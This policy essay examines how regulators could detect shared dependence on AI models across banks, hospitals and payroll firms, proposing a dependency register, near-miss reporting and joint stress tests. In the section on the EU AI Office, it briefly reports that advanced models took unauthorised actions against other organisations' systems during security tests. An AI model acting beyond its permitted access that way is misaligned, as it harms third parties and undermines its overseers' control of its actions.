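Some of the bodies that now monitor AI test what models can do, others record individual incidents, and a few count how many firms depend on the same supplier. Only these counts would reveal a slow build-up of shared dependency, and most of that work happens in finance. To act on the counts, a body also needs a mandate, independence and power, and no single institution had all three before 2008.

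### What financial authorities can count

In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board (FSB) describes its survey of authorities in 19 jurisdictions. Most of them collected some data on firms' use of AI, but fewer than half did so every year and none more often. Firms could usually decline to answer, and they used different definitions. Some counted a model they had bought and modified as a third-party model, while others counted it as their own, so two banks using the same model could give opposite answers.

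The FSB suggested indicators that would measure dependency more directly. Authorities could keep a register of the AI services that firms' critical operations rely on, and count how many of those services come from the same provider or closely connected providers and how many systemically important firms need them. For herding, the FSB could only suggest indirect measures, such as the number of firms using each popular model, because there is no direct measure of how AI models interact. Counting the banks that use a model doesn't show whether they use it to trade or to draft letters.

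British figures cited by the FSB show that such a count can reveal growing concentration. When the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked firms to name their main suppliers of AI models, the top three accounted for 44% of the names in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. But firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses that outside companies had set up for them as highly important, and each firm made that judgement alone. A bank may rate a tool as unimportant because it could send the work elsewhere for a day, without knowing that its competitors plan to send theirs to the same place.

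Some surveys are more frequent but collect less detail. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI or plan to. It does not ask which model they use, and its survey covers the largest financial firms unevenly.

### Warnings that mostly concern attackers

In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. He called cyber risk the most immediate concern from frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, according to the FSB's summary of the letter (FSB, 2026). The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* quotes his advice to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". He also said that many countries have no system for managing the deployment of such models, as Seers reported for Reuters.

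Bailey could only ask, because the FSB's decisions do not bind its members. The FSB has also drafted sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI, and planned to finish them by the end of the year, according to RegTech Analyst's *FSB sets AI guidelines for global financial institutions* (2026).

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March 2026 to "severe" in June, according to the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) explains why. The best AI models can turn a software flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, while human experts used to need days or weeks. They also find many more flaws. Banks may then have to choose between leaving some flaws open and installing fixes they have not properly tested, which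 can cause outages. Banks that use the same software would face this choice in the same week.

The extra repair work has already begun. The Bank of England reports that Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate.

The ESRB also mentioned the slower problem of dependence on a few AI providers, which depend in turn on cloud companies and shared open-source software. It added that even a single firm may struggle to know where it uses AI, since AI may be in its customer service, internal agents and suppliers' products. The ESRB plans to reassess the threat every quarter, much more often than authorities run their surveys. It has no direct power over banks, but the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest ones in the euro area, asked them for action plans by 31 October.

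Attackers are the more urgent danger, so it is reasonable to concentrate on them. But officials looking for intruders could miss a model that has started giving wrong answers without any break-in.

European authorities also have a problem with access, because the leading AI developers are outside the EU. The ESRB asked for measures to give the EU and its member states adequate access to new models. Without that access, they would have to rely on what developers and foreign governments chose to tell them.

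### What the Bank of England will be able to see

From 18 March 2027, British financial firms will have to report serious operational incidents and list their material third-party arrangements, the outside services that matter most to them. *PS7/26* (2026) sets out the rules of the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. *PS26/2* (2026), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), contains matching rules and notes that many reported incidents begin at a third party. Firms will report an incident in stages, and a failure at a supplier can count as an incident, as TLT's *New operational incident reporting rules for banks and CRR firms* explains.

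Regulators will then be able to compare the lists and see, for example, that twenty banks have chosen the same supplier. They may not see which model that supplier uses, because the banks may not know either. Some models may not appear, because firms can download them for free and have no contract to list.

The critical third party (CTP) regime gives regulators power over the suppliers themselves, and the Treasury decides which suppliers it covers. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* names Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as the first four, which came under oversight on 13 July 2026. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* says regulators can make these suppliers test how they would cope with severe disruption, report incidents to affected firms as well as to officials,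 and accept reviews by outside experts. Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system* reports that the EU has a similar regime, under which supervisors have named 19 critical providers.

Google Cloud had been under the regime for three months when its London data centre lost power in October. Three months is too soon to judge the regime, but the outage shows that oversight won't prevent every failure.

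The Bank of England judged in November 2026 that the regime "would only partially address some risks relating to frontier AI". It did not list the gaps, but some are clear. The first four companies are cloud and technology providers, and none of them is mainly an AI developer. The regime aims to keep services running and restore them quickly, so it does little about a model that runs without interruption but gives wrong answers. It also cannot stop a criminal from using a model that has no British financial customers.

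In July 2026 the Bank set up a Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum. Systemically important British financial groups with access to frontier models meet there with the FCA, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre to compare what they have learned. A bank could describe a problem there before it became a reportable incident. Smaller firms are not members, although they often rely more on bought-in software and have fewer specialists.

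A separate group, the AI Consortium, includes technology companies as well as banks. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members saying that suppliers often change their models at short notice and that firms know little about how the models work or when the next update is due. The members include employees of Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, who know things that officials need to learn but whose employers would have to pay for tougher rules.

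The Bank is also working with the Bank for International Settlements on Project Logos, a simulated market in which agents built on language models manage portfolios, so that officials can watch how the agents behave together. The Bank is adding AI to the scenarios in its cyber stress tests and expects to put more weight on many firms failing at once. One scenario it has considered starts at a small supplier that many firms share. Even if attackers never got in, the supplier might shut down its service as a precaution, stopping all its customers at once.

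These tools should give the Bank better data on shared dependency than any American regulator had on derivatives in 1998, but the Bank's mandate covers only the financial system.

### Bodies that test models or collect incidents

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do. In its cyber tests, models try to find software flaws and carry out attacks. The Bank of England notes that the longest task is 12 hours and that nobody defends the target, so a good score does not prove that a model could attack a well-protected bank. The results still help officials prepare for what criminals may soon be able to do, but the tests do not measure how many organisations use a model. AISI would have little reason to examine a mediocre model even if half the country's hospitals relied on it.

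Lawfare reported in October 2026 that an executive order in June had called for a voluntary framework giving the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell what officials test for. The government can act against developers, and in June it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. But the officials who run such a scheme answer to the president, who could end it at any time.

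On 3 December Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so some auditors may start work before they know what to check. The companies will presumably pay them, as issuers of securities paid credit rating agencies before 2008. An auditor could still help with systemic risk by asking whether a developer knows which customers use its model for essential services, since no outsider has a better list of them than the developer does.

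The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has more formal power over developers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a company to restrict or withdraw it. The AI Act also makes developers of the most capable models report serious incidents to the office without undue delay.

The Act leaves room for dispute over what developers must report. Its definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A company could argue that an outage it repaired in six hours was not irreversible, or that a near miss does not count because no harm occurred. The Record reports that during security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI, advanced models took unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems. An early-warning body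 would want to hear about every such case, including those that caused no serious damage.

Developers have fair reasons to prefer a narrow definition. If they had to report every odd output, the office would receive far more reports than it could read, and some reports would reveal weaknesses before anyone had fixed them.

The AI Act contains one rough measure of dependency. The Commission can consider how many people and businesses use a model when deciding whether it belongs in the Act's top class, and the Act presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 EU businesses have registered as users. This count covers every sector, but a florist counts as much as a hospital, and a hospital that uses the model through another company's product might not be counted.

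Public databases collect AI incidents without any legal duty to do so. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which the FSB lists as a possible source on cyber incidents, draws on news stories. But journalists rarely hear about a small error at a bank, and when they do, they may not know which model caused it.

| Body or scheme | Data | Mandate | Independence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Incidents and, from March 2027, links between firms and suppliers | UK financial stability | Strong | Strong over banks, partial over suppliers |
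| ESRB | What EU and national authorities supply | EU financial stability | Fairly strong | Persuasion |
| FSB | Surveys of its members | Global financial stability | Depends on its members | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | Model capabilities and serious incidents | The most capable models on the EU market | Part of the European Commission | Strong over developers |
| AISI | Model capabilities | Security risks from advanced AI | Part of the government | None over releases |
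| US pre-release access | Model capabilities, with details secret | Set by the president | Weak | Informal but considerable |
| Company auditors | One developer's controls | Set by contract and the coming standards | Probably paid by the developer | None of their own |
| Incident databases | Single incidents in the news | None in law | Strong | None |

None of these bodies is responsible for measuring how much banks, hospitals and other employers collectively depend on the same model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre perhaps comes closest because it works with many sectors, but it focuses on security rather than ordinary errors.

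### One flaw in banks, hospitals and payroll firms

Suppose in October 2027 a developer updates a model that many British companies use to read documents. The new version sometimes swaps the day and the month, reading 3/11 as 11 March instead of 3 November. It cannot make this mistake with dates after the 12th of the month, so most documents come out right, and the developer's tests miss the problem.

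Ten banks use the model to read payment instructions from business customers, and some payments due in early November go into the queue for the following year. Forty hospitals use it to read referral letters, and some patients get appointments months late. Five payroll firms use it to enter new employees' start dates, and some new staff receive no pay in November. Nearly all of these organisations bought the model as part of another company's software.

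The banks learn of the problem first, in early November, when customers ask why their payments have not gone out. Each of the ten banks finds about 600 affected customers and corrects their payments by hand. Suppose, for simplicity, that a bank has to report an incident once it affects 1,000 of its customers. None of the banks has to report, although the problem has affected about 6,000 customers in total.

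If one bank reports anyway, the PRA can use the new supplier lists to find other banks with the same document software and call them that day. This would be an improvement on the present. But other banks might have the same model inside different software, and the PRA would have no particular reason to consider whether hospitals use the model too.

The payroll firms find out at the end of November, when new employees ask about their pay. They complain to their software supplier, since no regulator supervises them the way the PRA supervises banks. The hospitals may take longest to find out, because a patient who never heard about the November appointment will not know to ask about it, and staff who notice the delay may blame a clerical error or a long waiting list.

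| Who | What they would notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | Complaints about late payments | Early November |
| PRA and FCA | A report from a bank, if one decides to send it | November, or never |
| Payroll firms | New staff without pay | End of November |
| The developer | Similar complaints from several software companies | Perhaps early December |
| Hospitals | Patients whose follow-up came too late | Weeks or months later |
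| Incident databases | News stories | After a journalist makes the connection |
| EU AI Office | A report, if the flaw also does serious harm in the EU and the developer learns of it | Months later, or never |

The developer would probably be the first to see that the complaints have one cause. It could correct the model within hours, but the wrong dates would still be in hospital diaries. Somebody would have to tell all forty hospitals to check their appointments since October, and the developer might not know which hospitals to contact, because its direct customers are software companies.

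If the update had crashed the model instead, everyone would have noticed within minutes, and the banks' regulators would probably have heard the same day. But officials would still have had no list of the affected hospitals and payroll firms, and no way to tell whether they were all about to switch to the same backup.

### A register of model dependencies

A register could save weeks in a case like this. Each provider of an essential service would record which AI model and version it uses, for what task, and what it would use instead. Once one bank had traced the error to the model, an official could look up everyone else who used it. Unlike Hadfield's proposed register of models, this one would list their users. EU financial firms already have to keep a register of their technology contracts, so this would extend an existing duty to more sectors and further down the supply chain.

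The paperwork would be affordable. If 5,000 organisations each spent ten working days a year on it, at £500 a day, the total would be £25 million. Keeping the register accurate would be harder, because models change every few months and a hospital may not know which models are in the software it buys. Software suppliers could help by reporting the models they use directly to the register, which would also let them keep the information from competitors.

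Security is the more serious objection. A full register would show an attacker which model to target to stop the most hospitals. The body that kept it would have to protect it and publish only totals. Those totals would still be useful, because a hospital that learned 70% of others shared its backup could choose a different one. The register could start with payments, emergency care and other services that people cannot do without for a day, which would keep it small enough to check.

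### Near-miss reports

American pilots can report near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the findings. The aviation regulator normally does not punish a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional mistake. A similar system for AI might have caught the date error in October, when a clerk at one bank noticed ten odd dates and corrected them before any payment was late.

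Reed and colleagues describe an incentive for firms to monitor their agents less, so as not to create evidence against themselves. Confidentiality would also weaken this incentive. But the protection would have to cover only near misses, so that a firm that had harmed someone could not hide it by filing a report.

False alarms would be common but manageable. Suppose 1,000 organisations each send 20 reports a year, and 40 of the 20,000 reports involve a fault that many organisations share. A screening method that catches 36 of the 40 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would flag about 435 reports, of which about one in twelve would involve a shared fault. If an expert needed two days to check each flagged report, four people could check them all in a year.

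Officials face a harder decision after the check, when they have a plausible warning but no proof. If they tell every user to stop using the model, they may cause the outage they fear. A quiet request to check a sample of recent documents would do much less harm if the warning turned out to be wrong.

### Joint stress tests

In a joint test, banks, hospitals, payroll firms and their suppliers would work through the same imagined failure, such as three days without a popular AI model. They might discover that they all planned to use the same backup, and that it could serve only a third of them. The Bank of England already runs exercises that cover many types of financial firm at once, so it could help design a joint test. The Bank's stated aim is to contain operational disruption and recover from it, not to prevent it entirely, and that aim suits hospitals too.

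Such tests take skilled staff away from other work, and a hospital can spare them less easily than a bank can. Like bank stress tests, they cover only failures that somebody has imagined. Testing for silent errors would be harder than testing for outages, but organisers could put a few wrong dates into a copy of each organisation's records and measure how long staff took to notice.

### An FSB for AI

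In a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modelled partly on the FSB. There is a good case for an international body. Bailey told the G20 that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (reported in Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). A German hospital could have the same date error as a British bank, and neither country's officials would have any routine way to find out.

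But the FSB gets results through its members, which include central banks and regulators that can give orders in their own countries. Few countries have regulators with similar power over AI, so a new board would have hardly anyone to carry out what it agreed. Governments also treat the most capable models as matters of national security and may not share what they know about them. Companies would worry that rivals and foreign officials might learn their secrets.

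A cross-sector body within one country would be easier to build. It could keep the register, receive near-miss reports and organise joint tests, while sector regulators went on supervising banks and hospitals. It would need a legal right to information from developers and software suppliers, and some protection from ministers who might not want to hear bad news. Without power to act, it could produce an accurate report that nobody had to follow, as the General Accounting Office did in 1994. Ordering a widely used model off the market would rarely be wise, so its most useful power might be to require essential services to keep a backup that does not depend on the same model, and to prove once a year that the backup works.
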